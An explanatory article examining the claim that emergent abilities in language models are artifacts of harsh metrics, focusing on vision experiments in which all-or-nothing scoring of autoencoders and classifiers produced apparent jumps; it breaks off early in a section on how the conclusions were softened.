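# Making emergent abilities appear in vision models by choosing the metric

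## The claim about language models that the vision experiments were built to test

In machine learning, an emergent ability is one that small models lack and larger models of the same design have, and that seems to appear suddenly and unpredictably as the models grow. Researchers began applying the term to large language models around 2022, after several of these models had failed at tasks such as three-digit addition at every size up to some threshold, then done them well at the next size. In 2023, three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps may come from how researchers score the models' answers and from too little test data, with no abrupt change in the models themselves. As part of their evidence, they trained small image-processing networks that improved gradually with size, then made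 jumps appear by changing only the scoring.

### What counts as emergent

A language model produces text one token (a word piece or a digit) at a time. Its size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers often train one design at several sizes, producing a model family. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Within a family, it tends to fall so regularly with size that researchers describe the trend as a "scaling law", but scores on particular tasks can behave quite differently.

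Arithmetic was the early example of an emergent ability in language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 family, reports ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random problems each, in which an answer counted only if it was exactly right. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions and fewer than 10% of the problems in every other test. The largest, with 175 billion, solved 80.2% of the three-digit additions and about a quarter of the four-digit problems. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compared accuracy on three-digit addition across model sizes. It was under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. They wrote that specific abilities can emerge "quite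 unpredictably and abruptly" even while the loss improves as predicted.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Performance stays near random guessing up to a threshold size and then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. The threshold also differs between model families. On one arithmetic benchmark, GPT-3's score began to climb at 13 billion parameters and that of LaMDA, a Google family, at 68 billion. The paper also cites a test of word meaning in context, which GPT-3 failed even at its largest size. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, but Google's PaLM later passed the test at 540 billion parameters without the redesign they had suggested.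 Soon after the paper, Wei compiled a list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which took 67 of its entries from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks for language models.

Schaeffer and colleagues drew two defining features of emergent abilities from this literature. The first is sharpness, meaning that an ability seems to go from absent to present almost at once. The second is unpredictability, meaning that the model size at which this happens seems impossible to foresee. Both features concerned them for safety reasons, because a model that gains abilities without warning might gain dangerous ones the same way. They doubted only these two features, not that larger models can do things smaller ones cannot.

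### How smooth progress can look like a jump

The alternative explanation begins with the scaling laws. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The constant c fixes the scale, and the exponent α is negative, so a larger N gives a smaller loss. The loss in question is the cross-entropy, which for one observed token equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. Undoing the logarithm gives the chance of getting a single token right:

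p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

This chance climbs toward 1 as the models grow, with no break anywhere. Now let the answer be L tokens long, as a sum may be L digits long, and let the metric, the rule that turns outputs into a score, be exact string match: 1 if the whole output equals the target, 0 otherwise. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chances multiply:

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

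Token edit distance is a gentler metric. It counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the target. Its expected value is roughly L(1 − p(N)), which is proportional to the per-token error rate.

To illustrate the difference, suppose c is one billion and α is −0.5, values picked for easy arithmetic, and the answer is five tokens long.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance of one correct token | Chance of all five correct | Expected wrong tokens out of five |
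|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.16 | 4% | 0.00001% | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

Increasing a model's size from one billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies its chance of getting a token right by about two and a half, but raises its exact-match score from under 1% to 61%.

In this formula, exact match moves the curve's rise toward larger models and leaves a long stretch of smaller models near zero, but it doesn't make the curve steeper on the customary logarithmic size axis. Multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as choosing a larger c. With the values above, the five-token curve reaches any given height at 25 times the parameters of the one-token curve, and the two curves have the same shape on that axis. Miranda said in an AIhub interview, *Are emergent abilities of large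 language models a mirage?* (2024), that the exponential is already there for a single token and that longer outputs aggravate it.

The other two factors in the explanation are the test's resolution and the range of model sizes available. Resolution, the smallest difference in score a test can show, is one divided by the number of test items. With 2,000 problems, the lowest score above zero is 0.05%. The smallest model in the table gets all five tokens right about once in seven million tries, so it will almost certainly score zero and look on a chart like a model with no ability at all. Gaps between the available sizes can mislead among the larger models. In March 2023, OpenAI's public interface offered four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so a gradual rise between them would look like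 a leap.

Multiple-choice questions need a slightly different argument, because the answer may be a single token. Multiple Choice Grade is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, a continuous metric that squares the gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. But a whole benchmark jumps only if many questions cross the 50% threshold at about the same model size, and the argument includes no separate reason why they should.

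Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics is rough. The derivation treats tokens as independent and equally prone to error, which they are not, and it ignores answers that are too long or too short. They write that one step in their appendix would "make most mathematicians cry". Their argument does not depend on the power law, which they use only to illustrate a loss that falls smoothly. They also softened their conclusion between drafts. In a figure caption in the preprint posted in May, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) wrote that the choice of metric creates emergent abilities, but in the published caption they wrote that it can explain the observations.

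### Rescoring the language models

The first test used GPT-3 because anyone could query it. Schaeffer and colleagues had models in the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When they scored the answers by exact match, the familiar jump appeared on answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs with token edit distance, the jump became a gradual rise. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Koyejo described the idea as partial credit: "How well does it predict the first digit? Then the second?"

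They also kept the harsh metric and generated more test problems, which let them measure accuracy at a finer resolution. Every model in the family then scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p(N)^L predicts. Four model sizes are not many for judging whether a curve is smooth. The rescoring is stronger evidence on the narrower question of how the metric affects the curve, because it changed only the metric and kept the same outputs.

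Outsiders had no access to the other model families with reported jumps, so for the second test they used published BIG-Bench results to check which metrics the jumps appeared under. They screened the results with a formula from the BIG-Bench paper, which divides the gap between a family's best and worst scores by the typical step from one size to the next. One big leap among small steps gives a high value. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. The screen may be too strict. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that the cutoff was 100, and they calculate that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5.

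The better-known figure comes from Wei's hand annotations, so it does not depend on that cutoff. In those annotations, emergent abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and Multiple Choice Grade and Exact String Match accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That share partly reflects how often people use each metric. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, so the jumps could have appeared under the others too.

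The third test required raw outputs, so they used LaMDA's, which BIG-Bench had published. They picked tasks on which LaMDA seemed to jump under Multiple Choice Grade and switched to the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The comparison is clean, but the sample is very small. Berti and colleagues count three tasks and note that one of them, on Swahili and English proverbs, showed no jump under Multiple Choice Grade either.

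Researchers suspected that metrics might matter before any of these tests were run. The BIG-Bench paper reported that cross-entropy improved smoothly on tasks where accuracy jumped, and discussed whether the metric was partly responsible. Schaeffer and colleagues credit this earlier discussion. Wei and colleagues also raised the possibility, and found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved at model sizes where the ordinary scores were still close to random. They nonetheless judged harsh metrics "at best an incomplete explanation", and later work has continued the disagreement. Schaeffer and colleagues turned the earlier suggestion into testable predictions, then tried to produce apparent emergence on purpose in vision models.

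### From removing jumps to creating them

When the researchers rescored language models, they always started with a reported jump, replaced a harsh metric with a softer one, and saw the jump disappear. A sceptic could accept these results and still hold that the model changed abruptly and that the softer metric was too blunt to register it. To answer that objection, one would want a case where everyone already agrees that progress is gradual. If a harsh metric produces a jump even there, a jump on a chart is not by itself evidence of an abrupt change in the models.

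As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, nobody had observed abrupt transitions in the capabilities of vision models, which made vision a suitable test. They give this absence as one reason why the jumps in language models attracted so much interest. (*Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (2025) has since described emergent skills in models that combine images with text.) Vision was also more practical to study because the group could train small image networks itself and choose their sizes, whereas several of the language models with reported jumps, including PaLM, were private.

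Miranda described the result to AIhub as "like an interventional experiment", in which researchers change one variable to see whether it causes the effect. The group changed the metric from soft to hard for three kinds of network, including a transformer, the architecture that language models use.

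## Image reconstruction scored by a pass mark

The simplest of the three kinds of network was an autoencoder, which compresses an input through a narrow layer, called the bottleneck, and produces an approximate copy from the compressed version. Schaeffer and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on CIFAR100, a standard collection of small color photographs of everyday subjects such as animals, plants and vehicles. They scored each autoencoder by the average size of its errors and by the share of photographs it copied well enough to pass. As the autoencoders got larger, the average error fell smoothly, but the pass rate seemed to rise sharply.

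### The networks and their two scores

Each network had a single hidden layer, the bottleneck, and the networks differed in how many units that layer contained. A CIFAR100 photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. If the networks took in all of these, each bottleneck unit would add about 6,100 parameters, and the plotted range of roughly 10,000 to a million parameters would run from one or two units to about 160. A network with 160 units can keep far more of the picture than one with two, which has to summarize a whole photograph in two numbers and can produce only a very crude copy.

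Researchers usually score an autoencoder by squared error. They subtract the copy from the original value by value, square the differences, combine them into one number per image, and average over the test images. By this measure, the family of autoencoders improved steadily as the bottleneck widened, and no new ability seemed to appear at any point.

For the harsh score, Schaeffer and colleagues defined a metric of their own. Writing M for the number of test images, x for an original and x̂ for its copy, it is:

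Reconstruction(c) = (1/M) Σ I[‖x − x̂‖² < c]

The symbol I[…] is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the sum runs over all the test images. An image passes if its squared error is below the cutoff c, and the score is the share of images that pass. How far an image's error is above or below the cutoff doesn't affect the score. The group wanted to show that a metric can be sharp without being a form of accuracy, which is the kind of score used in most of the reported jumps.

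They plotted the results for cutoffs of 0.003 and 0.004 and described a sharp and seemingly unpredictable ability to reconstruct images. The labels on the score axis stop at 0.4, so even the best network apparently failed on more than half of the photographs. Beside this chart they placed a published one showing a language model's jump in performance on Periodic Elements, a task that, according to the BIG-Bench task list, requires naming chemical elements from indirect descriptions of their place in the periodic table. They called the match between the two curves qualitative, meaning that the curves had similar shapes. Even a close match could not show that they had the same cause.

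The networks' errors were probably averaged over the values in each image before being compared with the cutoff c, although the formula contains a squared norm, which is a sum. Suppose that color values run from 0 to 1. If the cutoff of 0.004 applied to the total squared error over an image's 3,072 values, the typical error would be about 0.001 per value. That is less than a third of the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record, and no network with so narrow a bottleneck could copy photographs that closely. If 0.004 is instead the average per value, the typical error is about 0.06, or 6% of the brightness range, which is believable for a small autoencoder. The error axis of the group's other chart, with marks at 0.1 and 0.01, also fits an average. The argument holds either way, because dividing every error and the cutoff by 3,072 leaves the same images passing.

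Miranda described the metric more loosely in his AIhub interview, saying that a network scored one or zero depending on whether it got "more than a certain number of pixels right, more or less". The formula doesn't count correct pixels, so a copy can pass with every pixel slightly off or fail because of one badly wrong patch.

### Why the pass rate bends

If a photograph's reconstruction error shrinks steadily as the networks grow, its score jumps from 0 to 1 at some network size. That size differs between photographs. A plain blue sky is easy to copy and may pass with a handful of bottleneck units, while a leopard in long grass may need hundreds. The average score over a test set therefore rises in many small steps. CIFAR100's standard test set has 10,000 images, so each image that passes raises the average by only 0.01 percentage points, and the result looks like a continuous curve.

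The score is the fraction of test images whose error is below the cutoff c, or equivalently the cumulative distribution of the errors evaluated at c. As the networks grow, the whole distribution shifts toward zero. Few images pass while most of the distribution is still above c, many begin to pass as it crosses c, and then the score levels off because only the hardest images still fail.

An invented example shows how steep the climb can be. Suppose that the errors are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with median m and spread σ (the standard deviation of the natural logarithms). Then:

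share passing = Φ(ln(c/m)/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Suppose c is 0.004 and the median error halves from one network to the next.

| Median error | Share passing, spread 0.5 | Share passing, spread 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 0.3% | 8% |
| 0.008 | 8% | 24% |
| 0.004 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.002 | 92% | 76% |

The median error halves from each row to the next, so it would fall in a straight line on a logarithmic axis. But with the narrower spread, the first halving adds about 8 percentage points to the score and each of the next two adds 42. With the wider spread, the gains are 16, 26 and 26 points, which few people would call a jump.

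Steepness also depends on how fast the errors fall with size. If quadrupling the parameters halves the median error, raising the pass rate from 10% to 90% takes about a 13-fold increase in size with the narrower spread and about a 170-fold increase with the wider one. On a chart that covers a hundredfold range of sizes, as the autoencoder chart roughly does, the first would look like an ability appearing suddenly and the second like ordinary progress. Steepness depends only on the ratio of the rate at which errors fall, on a logarithmic scale, to the spread, so doubling that rate has the same effect as halving the spread.

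The metric's discontinuity can't explain the jump by itself. Schaeffer and colleagues call the metric discontinuous, which is true for a single image, but the same step function gives a gentle curve if the images vary enough in difficulty. A sharp curve also requires many images to cross the cutoff at similar sizes. Their account of multiple-choice questions didn't explain why many questions would cross a threshold together. With autoencoders, many images can cross together because a wider bottleneck tends to improve the copies of all the photographs at once.

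The jump seems unpredictable for a similar reason. Someone who saw only the first network's pass rate on a test of 100 images would see zero about three times in four and have nothing to extrapolate. Someone who had kept the errors from the first two networks in the table could see that the median had halved while the spread stayed the same, and forecast the rest of the column. With 10,000 test images, the first network's 0.3% pass rate would already show up as about 28 passing photographs, so a small test set is unlikely to have contributed much to the jump in the autoencoders.

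This account assumes that the errors form one cluster that moves gradually past the cutoff. If a system changed abruptly, its errors might instead form two groups, good and bad, with few in between. The distribution of errors can distinguish these cases, but the pass rate can't. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports such a check on language models trained to add numbers. The researchers replaced exact match with a continuous error, the largest loss on any token of the answer, and compared training runs that differed only in their random seed. The runs still fell into clusters, so a harsh metric could not be the whole explanation for those models. For the autoencoders, Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the average error, which is consistent with a gradual change but doesn't show the distribution.

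### Does it matter that the cutoff was invented?

Schaeffer and colleagues write that the jump appears "for particular choices of c", and they say openly that they designed the metric to produce it. A reader may reasonably ask what one can learn from a jump created on purpose.

Versions of this worry came up in the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. One commenter said that almost any smooth measure can be transformed until it looks like a jump, so emergence would be trivial if it meant only a nonlinear curve. Another argued that the jumps in language models are interesting because they occurred on natural metrics, such as accuracy, which people had chosen before they knew the scaling results. Nobody had designed the BIG-Bench tasks to display emergence. This argument doesn't apply to the reconstruction metric, which was chosen to produce a jump.

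The harsh metrics for language models often have a practical justification too. Wei points out in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any rule for giving partial credit to 37 would be arbitrary. For the autoencoders, the pass mark is the arbitrary choice, because squared error is the customary measure and no user needed copies with an error below 0.004.

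These are good reasons not to treat the reconstruction score as a measure of anything people value, but the experiment works even if the score isn't one. In the intervention Miranda described, the trained networks, the photographs and the copies all stay the same, so any jump must come from the new scoring rule, however artificial that rule is. Since a jump made this way is deliberate, the experiment can't show how often researchers have made one by accident.

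The objection that c was tuned is also weaker than it sounds. In the log-normal example, changing c moves the curve along the size axis without making it steeper on a logarithmic scale. A cutoff of 0.05 would pass 99% of the images even for the first network in the table, and a cutoff of 0.0005 would pass only 0.3% for the last, assuming the narrower spread, so either chart would look flat. A careful choice of c puts the rise within the range of sizes the researchers trained, but the steepness comes from the networks and the photographs. Real errors needn't be log-normal, and their spread may change with size, so this is only approximately true of the actual experiment.

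Some thresholds are part of the task. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak imagines an athlete learning to jump a one-meter hurdle. The height of the jump grows continuously with training, while the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Height corresponds to the quality of the copy and the hurdle to c, but changing the metric wouldn't help the athlete clear the hurdle. Barak admires the work of Schaeffer and colleagues but doesn't conclude that all emergent abilities are a mirage, partly because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require every step in a series to succeed.

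In the published version of their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues added the limitation that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and said they knew of no studies measuring whether human judgment has "emergent" thresholds. If viewers found every reconstruction useless below a certain quality and acceptable above it, a pass mark at that quality would be a sensible metric, and the resulting jump would reflect a difference that mattered to them.

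Research on image compression offers a partial answer. *Localization of Just Noticeable Difference for Image Compression* (2023) defines each picture's threshold as the lowest level of compression at which a viewer notices a difference from the original. *SUR-FeatNet* (2020) describes a procedure in which observers compare increasingly distorted copies with a reference image until they see a change. So individual viewers do have cutoffs, but these differ from person to person. The share of viewers who notice no change, called the satisfied user ratio, therefore follows a cumulative curve like the reconstruction score, except that it counts people instead of photographs.

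Zhu, Le Callet and colleagues (2022), in *On the benefit of parameter-driven approaches for the modeling and the prediction*, fitted curves to this share for 220 five-second video clips at four resolutions, using judgments from more than 30 viewers per clip. Several ordinary S-shaped curves came within about 1.5 percentage points of the observed shares on average. For a family of autoencoders, how sudden the curve looked would again depend on how much viewers differed and how fast distortion shrank as the models grew. A copy can also have a noticeable flaw and still be useful, so a cutoff based on usefulness would need its own experiment, with viewers judging the autoencoders' copies.

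## All-or-nothing scoring of digits and handwritten characters

The other two vision experiments used classifiers, networks that assign each image to one of several categories. Schaeffer and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognize handwritten digits and transformers to recognize handwritten characters. For both tasks, the share of images classified correctly rose gradually with network size. The researchers then scored the images in groups and gave credit only when a network got every image in a group right. Under this rule, the smaller networks scored close to zero and the larger ones seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

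### The two experiments

Schaeffer and colleagues trained digit classifiers from the LeNet family on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. LeNet is an early convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters that respond to local patterns such as strokes. The classifiers had very roughly 10,000 to 100,000 parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues scored them by subset accuracy, which is 1 if the network classifies all K digits in a group correctly and 0 otherwise. They chose this harsh metric to imitate those behind the reported jumps in language models, such as exact match.

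The appendix text describes a jump that appears as K increases from 1 to 5, but the chart shows groups of 6, 8 and 10. It adds that the effect is especially strong "when combined with sparse sampling of model sizes", meaning wide gaps between the sizes on the chart.

The character classifiers were small transformers with around a million parameters, trained on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Convolutional layers converted each image into a list of numbers. The transformer then read a sequence of images and their labels, and predicted the label of each image from what came before. Subset accuracy was 1 if the model labeled all L images in the sequence correctly, and 0 otherwise. The paper's text gives L as 1 to 5, but its charts show only 1 and 3.

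Beside each curve from all-or-nothing scoring, Schaeffer and colleagues placed a published curve from a language model. For the digits they used Grounded Mappings, in which a model has to learn how words such as compass directions apply to a small world described in text. Wei and colleagues had reported that only the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance on it. (Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the task to BIG-Bench, but Wei and colleagues took it from a separate paper by Patel and Pavlick.) For the characters they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. Ganguli and colleagues reported that DeepMind's Gopher models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on it and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%, with a smaller jump for GPT-3. As with the autoencoders, Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that the curves had a similar general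 shape.

### Calculating the harsh score from the ordinary one

Suppose a network classifies a fraction p of the digits in a pool correctly. The chance that it correctly classifies all K digits drawn independently from that pool is exactly p^K. This holds even if some digits are much harder than others, because every draw comes from the same pool.

| One image correct (K = 1) | All 3 correct | All 10 correct |
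|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 97.0% | 90.4% |

The metric shrinks differences between low single-image accuracies and magnifies differences between high ones. Improving from 50% to 80% on single images adds about 11 points to the ten-image score, while improving from 90% to 95% adds 25.

Anyone with the ordinary accuracy curve for the LeNet family could therefore have drawn the exact-match curve without running the networks again. This was not true of the autoencoders, because their average error doesn't determine how many images pass. The digit experiment is more a worked example of how exact match changes a smooth curve than a discovery about LeNet.

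Grouping also lowers the resolution of the score. MNIST's standard test set has 10,000 digits, which makes 1,000 separate groups of ten. A network that gets half of all digits right would pass about one group on average, and more than a third of the time it would pass none.

For the transformers, p^L is an approximation, because the images in a sequence share a context and errors may cluster. If a transformer is right 90% of the time at each of three positions, independent errors would give a score of 73%. The true score could be as low as 70%, if no sequence contained more than one error, or as high as 90%, if every sequence with an error had errors at all three positions.

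### Why the curve moves without getting steeper

The effect of grouping on a plot against network size depends on how p grows. Under the power law used earlier for language models, requiring L correct items has the same effect as a larger constant c:

exp(−L(N/c)^α) = exp(−(N/c′)^α), where c′ = c·L^(−1/α)

If α is −0.5, the delay is L², so the earlier 25-fold delay for five items becomes 100-fold for ten.

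| Size, as a multiple of c | One item correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2% | under 0.0001% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 73% | 4.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

From 4.2% onward, the right-hand column has the same values as the middle column, two rows lower. Climbing from 10% to 90% requires L(N/c)^α to fall from 2.30 to 0.105, a factor of about 22. L cancels out of this ratio, so the climb takes the same proportional increase in parameters at any L, about 480-fold when α is −0.5.

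This is consistent with the coin example in Windows on Theory, where Barak shows that the curve for the chance of k coins all landing heads becomes much steeper as k grows. Barak plots this chance against p, the chance of heads for a single coin, or against the logarithm of p. When p is near 1, a small gain in p produces a large gain in p^k. In a power-law family, however, small gains in p near 1 require ever larger increases in size, and the two effects cancel.

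If grouping doesn't steepen the curve, something else must make it look sudden. A chart that ends partway up the climb shows mostly a flat stretch near zero and then a rise, and wide gaps between model sizes make the rise look more abrupt. Wei notes that Google's PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. If α is −0.5 and the smallest of three models of these sizes scored 0.01%, the next would score about 4% and the largest about 33%.

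Real families follow this pattern only roughly. Random guessing gets 10% of digits right, whereas the formula falls to zero for very small networks. Accuracy may also have a ceiling, which grouping lowers. A family that never exceeds 98% on single digits can't exceed 82% on groups of ten. The effect of grouping also depends on the shape of the original curve, which Schaeffer and colleagues describe as an ordinary S-shaped rise for LeNet's single-digit accuracy. If that rise were logistic, the most familiar S-shaped curve, grouping would steepen it somewhat, so a climb that took a 100-fold increase in size for one digit would take about a 28-fold increase for ten.

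Taking logarithms twice gives a test of the formula, since ln(−ln(accuracy)) should fall in a straight line against ln N, with slope α. Changing L moves the line up or down but doesn't change its slope. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, applied this test to language models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. To measure very low success rates, they sampled up to 100,000 answers per question, stopping once one or two had passed. The points lay close to a straight line on a programming benchmark and two BIG-Bench tasks. They then predicted the largest model's performance using only the models up to 1.5 billion parameters, fitting each question separately. On the programming benchmark, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the model scored 5.990%. On a task of guessing films from emoji, the same method's prediction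 was about 19% too high.

Five of eight further tasks departed from the line, with growth that accelerated as the models got larger. Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of steps can't produce this acceleration if each step follows its own power law. The easy steps improve quickly at first, then the hardest step limits the whole chain, so growth slows. All-or-nothing scoring of a chain would therefore not explain those five curves, although each is based on only 20 questions.

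### Single-image accuracy is all-or-nothing too

Schaeffer and colleagues label their charts of single-image accuracy "No Emergent Ability", but accuracy on one image is also either 0 or 1. For a digit classifier, it is equivalent to Multiple Choice Grade with ten options. When language models' scores jumped under that metric, they blamed its discontinuity, yet their smooth baseline here uses the same kind of score.

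The average score can change smoothly even if the score for each image is discontinuous, as with the pass mark for reconstructed photographs. Miranda told AIhub that we should expect sharp jumps even for one-token answers, because accuracy "is literally a step function". The single-image charts for LeNet and the transformers don't show such jumps.

Brian King (2024) noticed a similar mismatch in a write-up of the paper for the Austin ML Journal Club. Schaeffer and colleagues described accuracy as prone to emergence, but the metric of that name showed no sign of it in their own screening of BIG-Bench, and they didn't discuss why.

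The tension also affects the choice of comparison curves. MMLU scores each question separately, without requiring ten correct answers in a row. Wei and colleagues had listed both MMLU and Grounded Mappings among the classification tasks that made them doubt the metric explanation, because performance jumped on them even though they don't require long, exactly correct answers. Grouping produced a harsh LeNet curve that may resemble the Grounded Mappings curve, but it can't explain the jump in Grounded Mappings. Answering a single exam question may still require several correct inferences, and rescoring the final answer wouldn't remove that requirement because it is part of the task.

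### When every item has to be right

The reconstruction metric had an arbitrary cutoff, but subset accuracy has obvious uses. A machine that reads five-digit postal codes must get all five digits right. With 95% accuracy per digit, it would read 77% of codes correctly, and with 99%, it would read 95% of them. The postal service would care more about the share of codes read correctly than about the accuracy per digit.

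Wei makes the same case for language models with the example of 15 + 23, and adds that researchers work to raise whatever score a benchmark reports, so the score should measure the behavior people want. Partial credit can also be a poor guide to how close an answer is. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) gives the example of a target of 21, for which a partial-credit metric rates 22 and 11 as equally wrong because each has one wrong digit, even though 22 is much closer.

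In the chains of reasoning that concern Barak, every step has to succeed however the task is scored, since one mistake can cause errors in all the later steps. The length of task a model can complete therefore rises very quickly with its accuracy per step. If errors are independent, a model with 90% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 7 steps, and a model with 99% accuracy has an even chance of completing about 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues from this relationship that task length may reflect economic value better than step accuracy does. Its experiments also show that step accuracy varies over a long task, and that models may correct their own mistakes, so p^K is only a first approximation.

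*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) studied diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise, and proposed that a model can combine several concepts in a picture only after learning every one of them. In the paper's toy calculation, a model learns each ability with probability p at every training step, so the chance of having all n abilities after t steps is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of having one ability reaches 90% after about 230 steps, and the chance of having all ten reaches 90% after about 455. As with the power law, requiring all the abilities at once mainly delays the rise.

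Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, looked for this effect in 20 language models, using questions about Korean holidays, ages and zodiac signs that take up to seven steps. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations solved almost none of the questions, and scores rose sharply above that level. Son and colleagues fitted a straight line to the weaker models' accuracy at each step, which predicted the stronger models' accuracy well at every step except the last. They suggest that errors accumulated along the way, which is plausible, but accumulating errors should also bend the curves for the later intermediate steps. The models also came from several developers rather than a single family.

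Miranda objects to the demand for exact answers because people don't grade one another this way. A student who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, Miranda told AIhub, and "we don't claim that a person doesn't know how to do math" over one mistake. This is a good argument against taking a score of zero to mean that an ability is absent. A network that reads half of all digits correctly has learned a lot about digits, even though it gets all ten right in only about one in a thousand groups of ten. The argument is weaker against Wei's point that a user still needs the right sum, and against Barak's point that one mistake still makes a chain of reasoning fail.

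Even if both sides agree that a harsh metric is appropriate, they can still ask whether its jumps are predictable. Anyone can predict the jumps for the digits from the single-image score, because the researchers built each group from single images. Barak points out that nobody knows how to break many real tasks into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved them. A developer might therefore forecast a language model's loss precisely without knowing which new tasks the model will be able to do.

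## What the vision result shows about language models

The vision experiments bear on language models by analogy. Harsh metrics made gradual progress in image networks look sudden, and most of the reported jumps in language models also appeared under harsh metrics, so they may have the same cause. In the conference version of their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that emergent abilities "may be creations of the researcher's choices". The group at first drew stronger conclusions, as did other people.

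### What a manufactured jump can prove

The experiments show that a harsh metric is enough to produce a jump in scores. Any particular jump in a language model could still have another cause, such as a sudden gain in ability.

The vision experiments can make a jump on a language model's chart much weaker evidence of an abrupt change, though they aren't evidence against one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a model is equally likely to have changed abruptly or gradually. They expect an abrupt change to produce a jump on the chart 90% of the time and a gradual one only 5% of the time. If they see a jump, they should be about 95% confident that the change was abrupt. If the vision experiments persuade them that gradual change produces such charts 60% of the time, the same jump should leave them only 60% confident. We can't estimate the real rate for gradual change from these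 experiments, because the group picked its metrics to make jumps appear.

Finding the cause of a particular jump requires testing the model that showed it, for example by rescoring the outputs of GPT-3 and LaMDA. Those tests are stronger evidence about language models than any result from a small image network.

The comparison between the vision curves and the language-model curves is also informal. Schaeffer and colleagues used a formula to score how emergent curves look in BIG-Bench, but they report no such score for the vision curves. They also report no test of whether the larger networks' results are harder to forecast from the smaller networks' results under the harsh scores than under the ordinary ones, so "seemingly unpredictable" describes only how the curves look.

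Chance is another possible source of jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a few of the many combinations might look emergent by luck. (They put the total at about a million, but their figures multiply to 88,000.)

### Whether vision models also change abruptly

Schaeffer and colleagues chose vision partly because they knew of no abrupt transitions in vision models. *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, attributes this to vision researchers not using the harsh metrics that language researchers use. That can't be the whole reason, because ordinary accuracy on single images is as harsh as Multiple Choice Grade.

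Researchers have since described sudden gains in models that handle images, but some of these gains occur while a single network is training, whereas emergent abilities in the usual sense appear across models of different sizes. The network lacks an ability for many training steps and then acquires it quickly. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* follows diffusion models through training, and *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* describes a skill that appears partway through it.

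A sudden gain during training can still make an ability jump as networks get larger. If every network trains for the same number of steps and larger ones reach the gain sooner, only those that reach it before training stops will have the ability. These reports therefore weaken the premise that vision models don't change abruptly. They barely weaken the inference, which requires only that the networks in the experiments improved gradually, as their ordinary scores suggest they did.

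### From "wholly responsible" to "some"

The Stanford HAI article appeared on May 8, 2023, ten days after the first version of the paper. It said readers needn't worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Schaeffer told the institute that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The article cited the vision result in support.

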